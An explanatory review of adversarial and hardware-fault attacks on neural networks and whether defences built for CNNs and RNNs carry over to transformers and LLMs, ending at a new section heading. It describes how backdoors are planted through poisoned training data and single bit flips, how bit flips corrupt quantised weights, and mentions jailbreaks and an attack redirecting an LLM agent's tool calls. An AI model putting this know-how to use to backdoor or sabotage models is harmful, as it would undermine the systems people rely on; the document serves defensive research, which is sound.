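# Defending transformers against adversarial and fault attacks: how far defences built for CNNs and RNNs carry over

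## Four kinds of attack and three kinds of network

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Researchers designed and tested many of those defences on two older families of neural network: the convolutional neural network (CNN), used mostly for images, and the recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence such as text or speech one step at a time. Most large AI systems, including the large language models (LLMs) that learn to predict text, now use a third family, the transformer, introduced in 2017. Whether a defence built for one family still works on another depends on what the attacker can change and how that change spreads through the network.

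All three kinds of network pass numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights (also called parameters) and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay unchanged in memory while the model is in use. Activations are temporary, and each new input produces new ones.

### What the attacker can reach

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. A common example comes from an experiment described in the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in which black and white stickers on real road signs defeated a road-sign classifier. Simple changes can be enough. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, investigators found 100 adversarial ones, made with techniques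 such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. People who type the input to a language model have the same kind of access, but NIST classes their attacks as prompting and prompt injection and reserves the term "evasion" for attacks on models that classify or predict.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples, which damages the finished model. Spam filters were an early target. In a 2008 attack that NIST describes, the attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on those messages began to reject legitimate mail too. That attack degrades the model for all users, whereas targeted poisoning aims at a few chosen inputs. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot set the labels on the poisoned examples, as when a security company collects suspicious files from the public and labels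 them itself. NIST also counts direct tampering with a model's parameters as "model poisoning", but limiting the term to corrupted training data is more useful here because it separates poisoning from attacks on stored weights.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be as simple as a small white square in the corner of a photograph, which makes the classifier return the attacker's label while it works normally on other photographs. The attacker usually plants the backdoor during training and presents the trigger after deployment. According to NIST, no other attack in the literature needs control of both training and test data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes the standard method. The attacker adds the trigger to M of the N training examples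 and either changes their labels to the target (a dirty-label attack) or leaves them correct (a clean-label attack). The poisoned share M/N is small, and was 1, 5 or 10 per cent in the models examined in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026). Some triggers are a local patch, some are a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, and some vary with each image.

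Fault injection attacks the machine and leaves the data and the input unchanged. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2021 overview, defines it as manipulating a network's output through faults in its parameters or in the data or control path of the hardware. A common setting is a rented server, where one customer's program can flip bits in the memory that holds another customer's model. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated such bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor, cutting the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%.

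Faults in stored weights last longer than faults in the running computation. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) models them separately, as weight faults and neuron faults. A weight fault stays until somebody reloads the model, so the experiments kept each set of weight faults in place for 1,000 images. A neuron fault corrupts an activation, which the next image overwrites, so the experiments used new neuron faults for every image. Such faults can also occur by accident, and Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, mention cosmic radiation and overly low supply voltage as causes. Engineers call accidental, transient faults soft errors.

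These four categories overlap because evasion, poisoning and fault injection are defined by the attacker's point of access, while a backdoor is defined by its result and can be planted in several ways. Besides poisoned data, Abad and colleagues list malicious code in the training software and direct edits to the weights. Liu and Chen cite an attack called ONEFLIP that plants a backdoor by flipping a single bit. A defence that inspects training data would miss ONEFLIP, even though the resulting behaviour is the same as that of a backdoor planted through poisoned data.

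### How to score an attack and a defence

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. Its clean accuracy, its accuracy on unmodified inputs, is 95%. If an attacker then changes every image slightly, within an agreed limit, and the classifier labels only 400 correctly, its robust accuracy for that attack and limit is 40%.

Researchers usually state the limit as a distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, ℓ2 is the straight-line length of the whole change, and ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed. Robust accuracies measured under different limits are not comparable. A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better search might have found a harmful change that the attack missed. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the limit alters the answer.

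Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. For a backdoor, the attacked inputs are those that carry the trigger. Clean accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues tested twelve backdoored transformers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The attacks succeeded on 97.6% of triggered images on average, yet clean accuracy averaged 95.4%. The average leaves out models on which the attack worked less than 90% of the time. Only 2.3% of the triggered images still received their original label. The paper abbreviates this last figure as RA and calls it "recovered accuracy" in one place and "robust accuracy" in another. Because it is measured on triggered images, it is not comparable with robust accuracy measured against evasion.

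An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. An adaptive attack is designed around a known defence. NIST cites one team that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and another that circumvented thirteen published defences to show how to design adaptive attacks. Off-the-shelf attacks alone are therefore a weak test of a defence, but Abad and colleagues found that papers proposing backdoor defences almost never include tests against adaptive attacks.

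### Convolution, recurrence and self-attention

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of neighbouring inputs. With a window three positions wide, the output at position i is

y_i = a·x_(i−1) + b·x_i + c·x_(i+1)

and the same three weights a, b and c serve at every position. An image CNN uses square windows and many sets of weights at once, with a simple nonlinear function after each layer. Anything outside the window has no influence on that output until a later layer.

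Recurrence works in time. The network keeps a hidden state h and updates it at each step from the previous state and the current input:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

Earlier inputs can affect the current step only through this state. The best-known refinement, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each update. Because step t needs the result of step t−1, a computer cannot process all the steps of a sequence in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gave this limitation as a reason for dropping recurrence altogether and named the resulting network the transformer.

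A transformer's input is a row of tokens, each a word piece or a patch of an image, and each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. Self-attention replaces every token by a weighted average over the tokens, and it computes the averaging weights from the tokens themselves. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every key, which gives one score per token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores moderate. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. Those are the weights for averaging the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

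softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The division offsets the growth of scores with vector length. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors tend to give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where the gradients needed for training are extremely small. Their model ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, with keys of length 64. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately, using the same weights at every position.

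Convolution and attention are more alike than their formulas suggest, since both compute weighted sums over positions. *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) describes attention in transformers as a convolution that selects its inputs by content rather than by position. Attention by itself therefore doesn't account for the order of its inputs, so the designer has to add position information, usually as a vector that the model sums with each token's own.

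The networks also differ in computation and distance. In the table, n is the number of positions, d is the length of the vector at each position, and k is the width of a convolution window. The entries show growth rates without constant factors.

| Layer | Computation per layer | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²·d | 1 | 1 |
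| Recurrent | n·d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k·n·d² | 1 | n/k, or log_k(n) if dilated |

For the last cell, the textbook *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives only the logarithm, while the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives n/k. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the logarithm holds for dilated convolutions, whose windows skip over positions at widening intervals, and n/k holds for ordinary windows of adjacent inputs.

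### One change, followed by hand

In a row of five positions numbered 0 to 4, how does a change to the input at position 0 reach position 4?

In a CNN with convolutions three wide, an alteration at position 0 moves one position per layer, so it needs four layers to reach position 4. Its size on arrival depends on the weights. If every weight is one third and we ignore the nonlinear functions, the alteration is divided by three at each layer along the only available route and arrives at 1/81 of its original size, or about 0.012. Practical CNNs need fewer layers because they shrink the image between layers, so one step in a late layer spans many of the original pixels.

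In a recurrent network, suppose that each update multiplies the old state by 0.5 before adding the new input. The alteration then halves at each step, falling to 0.0625 of its original size after four. With a factor of 1.5 it would instead grow about fivefold over the same four steps, and an LSTM's gates can change the factor from one step to the next.

In attention, a change to one token can affect the output in two ways, through the value that the layer averages and through the weights of the average. Suppose four tokens have equal scores, so softmax gives each a weight of 1/4. If one token's value changes, a quarter of that change reaches the output in a single layer, however far away the token is. If that token's score rises by 3, its share before normalisation grows from 1 to e³, about 20.1, while the other three stay at 1. Its weight becomes 20.1/(20.1 + 3), or 0.87, and the other three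 weights fall from 0.25 to about 0.04 each. Because the weights also depend on the input, attention's response to its input is harder to bound than that of a layer with fixed weights.

The figure of 0.87 is high largely because there are only four tokens. Among 1,000 tokens with otherwise equal scores, the same increase of 3 would raise one token's weight from 0.001 to only about 0.02, and reaching 0.87 would take an increase of roughly 8.8. In a trained model, the scores are seldom equal before the increase. Distance plays no part in the sum, even for longer inputs.

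### Tokens, patches and the summary token

Vaswani and colleagues note that models before the transformer already used attention, nearly always alongside a recurrent network. They claimed that the transformer was new in relying on self-attention with no recurrence or convolution. Among the other parts of a modern transformer, only the summary token and the key-value cache need attention to make sense. The rest are common in transformers but also appear in CNNs and RNNs.

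Text tokens are an example. A tokeniser cuts text into word pieces from a fixed list (about 37,000 in the original English–German transformer), and a lookup table turns each piece into a vector. Recurrent translation systems used word pieces too.

Images need another step because attention compares every token with every other, and a 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels, which would make almost 69 billion pairs. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) avoided this with the vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of height H and width W with patches P pixels on a side yields N = HW/P² tokens, so halving P quadruples the number of tokens. A 512 by 512 image with 16-pixel patches yields 1,024 tokens and about a million pairs. A single learned linear map, the patch embedding, turns the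 pixels of each patch into a vector.

The map is the same for every patch, so it is in effect a convolution whose window moves a full patch at a time, and even this part of a ViT resembles a CNN. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built hybrids that take their tokens from the output of a CNN. The two kinds of network differ more after this step. A CNN has the two-dimensional neighbourhood built into every layer, while a ViT uses it only to cut the patches and to adjust the position vectors for a new image size. Otherwise, a ViT has to learn from data which patches are near each other.

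To classify an image, a network must reduce many positions to one answer. The ViT does this with an extra token, written [CLS] or [class], which is a learned vector placed at the start of the sequence and corresponds to no patch. Attention adds information from the patches to this token as it passes through the layers, and the classifier uses only its final state. The idea came from BERT, a language model. RNNs don't need an extra token because their last hidden state already summarises the sequence. Transformers can also work without one. Swin, a well-known variant for images, has no [CLS] token, so Karayalçin and colleagues averaged over all its tokens when they needed a single vector for a whole image.

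### The residual stream and normalisation

Attention and the feed-forward network each compute an update and add it to the token's existing vector. This design, called a residual connection, came from CNNs, where it gave the ResNet family its name. A transformer typically keeps the vector the same length from the first layer to the last (512 numbers in the original model, 1,024 in the "Large" ViT), whereas a ResNet changes the shape of its activations from stage to stage.

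That constancy allows a different view of the network, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed for language models. It treats the running sum, called the residual stream, as the main object, which every component reads from and writes back to. Karayalçin and colleagues describe attention as moving information between tokens and the feed-forward parts as working on one token at a time. A learned feature corresponds to a direction in the stream, a particular mixture of its coordinates. There can be more such directions than coordinates, and they need not line up with any single neuron. Methods that search for a few neurons responsible for an attack are therefore less well justified here than in a CNN, though how much less has to be tested by experiment.

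Networks whose sums grow from layer to layer would be hard to train without normalisation, which controls the scale of the sums by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The two common versions calculate these statistics over different sets of values.

Batch normalisation, the usual choice in CNNs, computes the mean and variance of each channel over the current batch of images during training. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the method, replaces these with fixed averages at run time, so that the output depends only on the input and the normalisation becomes a simple linear transform. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) notes that these averages are unusual among learned quantities because training estimates them from the data without gradient descent. A deployed CNN therefore stores a few statistics of its training set for each channel.

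Layer normalisation takes its statistics from within a single example. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, compute the mean and variance over all the units in a layer, afresh for each input, in exactly the same way during training and afterwards. In a transformer this happens separately for each token. Suppose a token's vector is (1, 2, 3, 6). Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation 1.87, so layer normalisation yields roughly (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). If the last entry jumps to 14, the mean and deviation move as well and the result is (−0.76, −0.57, −0.38, 1.72): all four numbers have changed, and the large one hardly at all. Batch normalisation with a stored mean of 3 and deviation of 1.87 for each channel would have left the first three alone and sent the last to 5.88. (Both methods usually go on to apply a learned scale and shift, left out here.)

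There is some reason for the habit of associating batch normalisation with CNNs and layer normalisation with transformers. Ba and colleagues designed layer normalisation with recurrent networks in mind, and *iRNN* (2021) uses it in an LSTM. *Recurrent Batch Normalization* (2016) applied batch normalisation to the LSTM instead. According to *Batch Layer Normalization, A new normalization layer for CNNs and RNN* (2022), layer normalisation works less well than batch normalisation in convolutional layers, which helps to explain why CNNs kept batch normalisation. However, the ResNets that Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared with their ViT used a third method, group normalisation. Transformers also differ in where they normalise, since the 2017 model did so after each update and the ViT does so before.

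### Generation and the key-value cache

A language model generates text one token at a time. It reads the text so far, produces a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. Recurrent and transformer language models both work this way.

A transformer can store its record of the text so far in a key-value cache. During both training and generation, a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives it a weight of zero, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Later text therefore cannot alter an earlier token's keys and values, and a program can compute them once, store them and reuse them at every later step. Unlike an RNN's state, which has a fixed size, the cache grows with the text. In a decoder with the original transformer's dimensions, which has six layers with 512 numbers each for keys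 and values, every token adds 6,144 numbers, and a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 6.1 million.

The cache is part of the running computation, not the stored weights, because the program builds it anew for each text. But it lasts longer than an ordinary activation. Cached keys and values remain in memory, and in use, until the text is complete, whereas an image classifier overwrites its activations with each new image. A ViT that classifies images in one pass does not need a cache.

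### Pre-training and 8-bit weights

Transformers also tend to differ from older networks in how they are trained. Pre-training, a long round of general learning on a very large dataset, is followed by fine-tuning, a shorter round that adapts the model to a particular task. LLMs learn this way from vast quantities of text. For images, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, without strong regularisation (measures that discourage memorising), fell a few percentage points short of ResNets of comparable size. With 14 million to 303 million pictures, the ViTs caught up and then did better.

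The lead was small, though, because the strongest CNNs had also been pre-trained. After pre-training on the same 303 million images, the large ViT reached 87.76% on ImageNet and BiT-L, a large ResNet, reached 87.54%, although the ViT used less than a tenth of the computation. The first transformer, by contrast, learned to translate from 4.5 million sentence pairs without separate pre-training. Transformers are usually pre-trained, but CNNs can be too, so an experiment that compares a pre-trained ViT with a CNN trained from scratch changes both the architecture and the pre-training.

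Finally, the weights of a deployed model often sit in memory at reduced precision. In the common 8-bit form, each weight becomes a whole number between −128 and 127, together with a scale factor that many weights share. Liu and Chen describe the arrangement for LLMs, with one scale s for each output channel of a layer:

q = clamp(round(w/s), −128, 127), and at run time w ≈ s·q

With a scale factor s of 0.01, a weight of 0.374 is stored as the integer 37 and converted back to 0.37. The effect of flipping a bit in that integer depends on the bit's position. Flipping the lowest bit turns 37 into 36 and the weight into 0.36, while flipping the highest, which carries the sign, turns 37 into −91 and the weight into −0.91. Doubling s doubles every weight in the channel. The 32-bit floating-point format has a far wider range, so flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

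Besides its 8-bit weights, a stored transformer therefore holds scale factors. It also holds a table of token vectors and the learned scales in layer normalisation, each of which Liu and Chen treat as a separate target. This rounding, called quantisation, is not specific to one architecture. *iRNN* describes a recurrent network that runs on integers alone, and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* reports an early bit-flip attack on quantised networks, with results for two CNNs, AlexNet and ResNet-50. LLMs pose a particular problem for low-precision arithmetic because a few of their activation channels persistently have far larger values than the rest.

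## How much defence research covers each architecture, and why

Backdoor defences have the clearest record of which networks researchers test. Abad and colleagues collected the 181 papers on the subject that appeared between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on security (IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and five on AI (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR and AAAI). They added two defences from other venues, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because later studies often use them for comparison. For each of the 183, they recorded the datasets, model types, attacks and rival defences used in the experiments.

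More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. Most papers tested their defences on one to three types of model, usually including a version of ResNet. Abad and colleagues worry that defences developed this way may exploit features of ResNets or simple convolutional layers, and so stop working when the architecture changes.

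Two of the survey's findings need care because it reports them inconsistently. The introduction gives 73% as the share of defences tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the conclusion gives it as the share tested *only* on those two datasets. The second version can't be right, because the survey also found that papers most often use three datasets. The introduction also claims that defences almost never face adaptive attackers, but by the survey's own count, about 58% of the papers consider one.

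In their survey, Abad and colleagues rank the ViT family third among the models in use, behind ResNet and VGG, an older CNN, yet they describe transformers such as ViTs as "largely unexplored". Both could be true. The survey divides CNNs into at least seven groups, so a single ViT group can rank high while CNNs still account for most of the experiments. Researchers can also develop a method on ResNets and add one ViT at the end. The ranking is good evidence that researchers test on ViTs but weak evidence that they design defences for them.

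The survey probably undercounts work on transformers because it omits journals and the main language-processing conferences, such as ACL and EMNLP, where many defences for text models appear.

Two broader counts cover evasion and poisoning but are of little use for comparing architectures. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the works cited by 16 review papers and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, but did not record which networks those works used. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, examined 93 threats from incident databases and the literature and concluded that CNNs are among the most targeted models. Their examples of CNNs include GPT-2, which is a transformer, so the result can't be used to compare the two architectures.

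### Hardware faults and the tools for studying them

In hardware reliability research, *Evaluation and mitigation of faults affecting Swin Transformers* (Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2023) describes a decade of "huge effort" on CNNs and very few studies of transformers. *Forget and Rewire* (Nazari, Makrani and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a defence for the linear layers of transformers, reports that bit-flip attacks are well studied on "Deep Neural Networks" but less so on LLMs and ViTs. That wording doesn't separate CNNs from other older networks, so the evidence on deliberate bit flips is less specific to CNNs.

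Fault-injection tools have the same history. These programs corrupt chosen values inside a model so that researchers can measure the damage without tampering with hardware. *GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) reviews four of them: TensorFI (2018), BinFI (2019), PyTorchFI (2020) and GoldenEye (2022). It finds that they focus on CNNs or general feed-forward networks and often have limited support for transformers. The faults they inject also tend to be coarse, such as setting random neurons or weights to zero.

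Howard's tool, GoldenTransformer, can inject faults into parts that a CNN lacks, by corrupting the attention mask or switching off individual attention heads. It can also flip bits in weights and add noise to activations. A severity setting controls how strong or frequent each fault is, so a researcher can increase it gradually and watch the model degrade.

Howard tried the tool in two small experiments. In the first, he added random noise to the weights of DistilBERT, a compact language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, one layer at a time. With 30 trials per layer on 50 reviews, accuracy fell whichever layer he corrupted. The paper reports results for ten transformer layers, but the standard DistilBERT has six, so the comparison between layers is doubtful. In the second, he flipped single bits in GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which rises as a language model gets worse at predicting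 text. Only one of the ten layers tested showed a statistically significant increase. But he flipped bits only in the mantissa, the part of a floating-point number that holds its digits, and not in the exponent, where flips are more dangerous. Howard calls both experiments proofs of concept, and they provide little evidence about how robust transformers are.

He also believes that GoldenTransformer is the first open-source fault-injection toolkit specific to transformers. That may be true of tools built around attention heads and masks, but researchers had already injected faults into transformers by other, less convenient means. Gavarini and colleagues tested a Swin transformer in 2023 with SCI-FI, a general injector for PyTorch models. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, mention another injector, LLTFI, which works on a compiler's intermediate code and which its developers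 used to trace faults through an LLM.

By 2026, new fault research was no longer focused on CNNs. *LM-Fix* (2025) and *BitFlipScope* (2025) both offer ways to find bit-flip damage in language models and recover from it. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) extends an existing GPU fault injector to place several faults in one run of an LLM. Huang and colleagues built another injector, LLMFI, which lets the user choose the layer and the stage of text generation at which a fault occurs, and applied it to three LLMs on 13 tasks. Attacks now target LLMs too. Liu and Chen cite Flip-Agent, a bit-flip attack that can change which tools an LLM-based agent calls.

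Huang and colleagues still call the effect of soft errors on LLMs "largely unexplored". They are presenting a new tool, so they have a reason to stress the gap it fills, and the same applies to similar remarks by Howard and by Nazari and colleagues. The older literature on CNNs is probably still larger, but none of these papers includes a count.

### How many defences were built for RNNs

The evidence suggests that less defence research covers RNNs than CNNs. Recurrent networks (LSTMs and a simpler relative, the GRU) form one of the 15 groups of models in the backdoor survey by Abad and colleagues, but they aren't among the five most used, which are ResNet, VGG, the ViT family, custom CNNs and DenseNet (another CNN). Howard's review of fault-injection tools mentions none built for recurrent networks.

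Defences against evasion have received more research, though still not much. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) refers to "many" empirical defences for RNNs, such as adversarial training, which come without a proof of robustness. It describes only "a few" certified defences and cites two. Both cover an attacker who changes a single element of the sequence, such as one word, but practical attacks on text often change several. *RNN-Guard*, published six years after the transformer, was the first certified defence against changes to several elements, as far as its authors knew.

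Speech recognition is one of the main uses of RNNs, so the number of papers on defending it gives a rough idea of how much defence research covers RNNs. In Zhang's sample, a 2021 review of attacks on speech and speaker recognition cites 20 defence papers, and a 2022 survey of speaker recognition cites 16. Not all of those defences concern recurrent networks, and the two lists may overlap. A 2023 review of certified robustness for neural networks in general cites 162.

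Researchers built most of the older defences for CNNs. They built far fewer for RNNs, mainly against evasion in text and speech. This matters when judging whether experience with older networks carries over to language models, because LLMs took over many tasks from RNNs, but the defences available to carry over come mostly from image classification.

### Text models and LLM security

Work on language gives the strongest evidence that researchers have not neglected transformers in general. Abad and colleagues found that text received more attention in backdoor research from 2022 onwards, though images still dominated. Among the newest papers in their survey, all three defences from the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy deal with pre-trained or fine-tuned models, and one, BAIT, scans LLMs for backdoors.

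There is already a lot of research on LLM security. Four surveys in Zhang's sample cite 86 defence papers in total, though this may count some papers more than once. Another review, on guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), cites 58 defences and 35 attacks. Nearly all of this work is about transformers, because nearly all LLMs are transformers.

However, much of it addresses a different threat. A guardrail typically inspects the user's prompts or the model's answers, which requires no knowledge of the network's layers. It won't detect a flipped bit in a stored weight, although it may catch some of the harmful output that results. The many jailbreak defences therefore don't make up for the shortage of transformer defences against poisoned data or hardware faults. That shortage is clearest in backdoor defences for images and in fault research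 up to about 2024.

### Dates, benchmarks and baselines

Gavarini and colleagues say that fewer studies examine transformers because transformers are newer than CNNs. This explanation fits evasion attacks well. According to Zhang, researchers showed in 2014, three years before the transformer and six before the ViT, that tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. Anyone working on defences for image classifiers in that period would naturally have used a CNN.

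Age explains less for the other attacks. The first backdoor attacks on neural networks, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017, the same year as the transformer, and the first defences in the survey followed in 2018. The paper that introduced the bit-flip attack on neural networks, which *BitFlipScope* cites, came out in 2019. Language researchers already had transformers by then, but image researchers did not get the ViT until 2020.

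Even for images, transformers were available before most of the defence papers appeared. The survey's yearly figures for the nine conferences are one paper in 2018, three each in 2019 and 2020, 15 in 2021, 24 in 2022, 51 in 2023 and 48 in 2024, with 36 more in an incomplete count for 2025. So 159 of the 181 papers appeared in 2022 or later, at least a year after the ViT. Researchers could have used a transformer as their main test in those papers, but most evidently preferred a ResNet.

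Inherited benchmarks are a more convincing reason. The most popular test set, CIFAR-10, favours CNNs over ViTs. Its images are only 32 pixels on a side, so a ViT with the usual 16-pixel patches would divide each one into just four tokens for self-attention to compare. Researchers can enlarge the images or use smaller patches, but either choice adds work and makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones. A small ResNet also learns CIFAR-10 well from scratch, without the pre-training that ViTs tend to need.

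Baselines, the earlier defences with which a new one is compared, have a similar effect. Most papers in the survey used five or six. The newest of the five most common baselines dates from 2021, and BadNets and Blended are still the most common attacks. Researchers who want a fair comparison with an older defence have good reason to use the model on which it was first tested. There are fewer obvious baselines for ViTs. Abad and colleagues list one paper in the survey, a ViT defence based on processing image patches that was presented at AAAI in 2023, among four that compare their method with no earlier defence. They don't explain why this paper has no baselines, but a lack of suitable ones for ViTs is a plausible reason.

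### The cost of experiments

How much more computing a study needs for a large transformer depends on whether the defence involves training. Many backdoor defences retrain the model under test, and some also train auxiliary models, often from scratch. Abad and colleagues ran some of the published defences on four networks, all far smaller than an LLM. Their 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, and the project used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Several ImageNet runs hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

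Liu and Chen raise the same problem for bit-flip defences. Retraining a network to tolerate flipped weights is much less feasible with billions of parameters, and it may also reduce the model's ordinary performance. They give this as a reason to look for defences that need no training.

Fault studies usually need only a trained model, so they take far less computing than defences that require retraining. Huang and colleagues note that a single NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor, can run a model with about 20 billion parameters, and their injector makes each prompt take only about 10 to 15% longer. The computing adds up because the model has to run again for each fault or set of faults. Gavarini and colleagues couldn't feasibly test every possible fault even in the smallest Swin, which has 29 million parameters, so they sampled fewer than 7,000 for each part of the network. They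 judged that a larger version would take more computing and teach them nothing new. Computing demands are thus a good reason for the scarcity of LLM defences that rely on retraining, but they only partly explain why fault research on transformers started late.

### Separate research communities

People who study images, language and hardware tend to publish in different places and use different models. The backdoor survey has some direct evidence of this, since 140 of the 160 defences it classifies by type of data handle only one type, such as images or text. Of the 20 that handle more than one, 70% work on the model's parameters and 20% work on its inputs (some do both). This makes sense because all networks have numerical weights, whereas a method that looks for a patch of odd pixels can't be applied directly to a sentence.

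Hardware researchers are even further removed from language research. The fault-injection tools that Howard reviews came from conferences on dependable systems, software reliability and supercomputing, not the nine venues in the backdoor survey. Gavarini and colleagues presented their work at a symposium on testing electronic systems. Howard observes that existing robustness studies of transformers mostly examined adversarial inputs, corrupted training data or distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), and did not simulate internal faults. By 2025, language researchers had plenty of experience with attacks on transformers, but much of it had not reached the people who build fault injectors.

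### Incentives that favour attacks

Zhang argues that academic research rewards attacks more than defences. An attack paper needs to break only one system under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work across many models, datasets and attackers without degrading the model's normal performance. A new kind of model widens this gap because it immediately gives attackers a new target. Zhang points to the rush of papers on membership inference after the release of the GPT models. Membership inference tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. A review of this research cites 43 attack papers and eight defences.

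The totals are less lopsided than that example, with 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper across the 16 reviews. That ratio depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. The review of certified robustness cites 162 defences and only 19 attacks, while a review of black-box attacks cites 172 attacks and five defences. In a separate set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. The breakdown by venue is more informative. Security conferences and journals had 2.1 attack papers for each defence paper, and the computer-vision conference CVPR had 4.6, but NeurIPS and ICML had slightly more defences than attacks.

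Zhang also considers whether the imbalance is healthy, because researchers must understand how systems fail before they can protect them. He accepts this for young subfields but not for well-studied ones such as adversarial examples, and adds that the gap widened as the field grew. On that reasoning, it would be normal for attacks on transformers to outnumber defences for a time, at least for attacks that researchers have only recently tried on them.

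These incentives can explain why defences for a new architecture appear after the attacks, but not why existing defences use CNNs so often, since an author gets no more credit for protecting a ResNet than for protecting a ViT. Inherited benchmarks and baselines, together with the cost of training, better explain the frequent use of CNNs.

Published papers may also understate how well companies protect their own models. Zhang notes that firms have good reason to keep their defences private, while attack papers are public almost by definition. He cites a review of model theft that reports no known industry defences against several kinds of attack, but he rightly doesn't take this as proof that none exist. Many of the largest LLMs run on their developers' own servers, so the public literature is a poor guide to how those transformers are defended.

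## Three views on whether transformers need their own defences

Researchers who want to protect transformers can build defences around the transformer's own parts, build defences that work on any network, or retune existing defences and test them fairly. Advocates of different options tend to write about different attacks, and most give only part of the argument.

### Build defences for transformers

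One view is that transformers need their own defences because they have weaknesses CNNs lack. Attackers can exploit attention, patch tokens or activation outliers (the few channels with persistently large values). On this view, defenders can also inspect or modify these features, which methods designed around convolution do not account for.

Karayalçin and colleagues state this conclusion outright for backdoors in ViTs. They say existing defences work well on convolutional models but much less well on ViTs, and they give structural reasons. Some detectors look for suspicious weights by measuring how strongly each channel of a convolutional layer can respond to a change in its input, a check that doesn't translate directly to a ViT. Other methods look for a small set of backdoor neurons, which suits a transformer's residual stream less well.

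The same structure may help defenders. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) proposes making a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced a ViT's answer, then blocking out the most influential one in case it holds a trigger. The paper describes such maps as less effective for CNNs. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) bases a detector on image patches instead. Karayalçin and colleagues argue that the ViT's design also makes it fairly simple to detect some stealthy backdoors from the weights alone.

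Liu and Chen argue that if a hardware fault changes a weight by Δw, and that weight multiplies an activation x, the layer's output changes by x·Δw. An activation 30 times larger therefore makes the immediate error 30 times larger. Their defence, Rotated Robustness, spreads the influence of outlier channels over many others. Nazari and colleagues, who proposed Forget and Rewire, also see an opportunity in the transformer's "unique architecture", particularly its linear layers. This is weaker support for separate defences, because CNNs have linear layers too, usually at the end.

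Karayalçin and colleagues concede that early ViT-specific defences, which look for odd attention patterns, perform poorly when the trigger is spread over the whole image. Attention weights also may not reveal what a model relies on. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes language-task experiments in which other researchers substituted very different attention weights and barely changed the output. An attacker might likewise keep a backdoor working while making the attention look normal. Karayalçin and colleagues respond that researchers need to understand better how ViTs represent backdoors, which they expect to lead to more robust defences.

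### Build defences for any network

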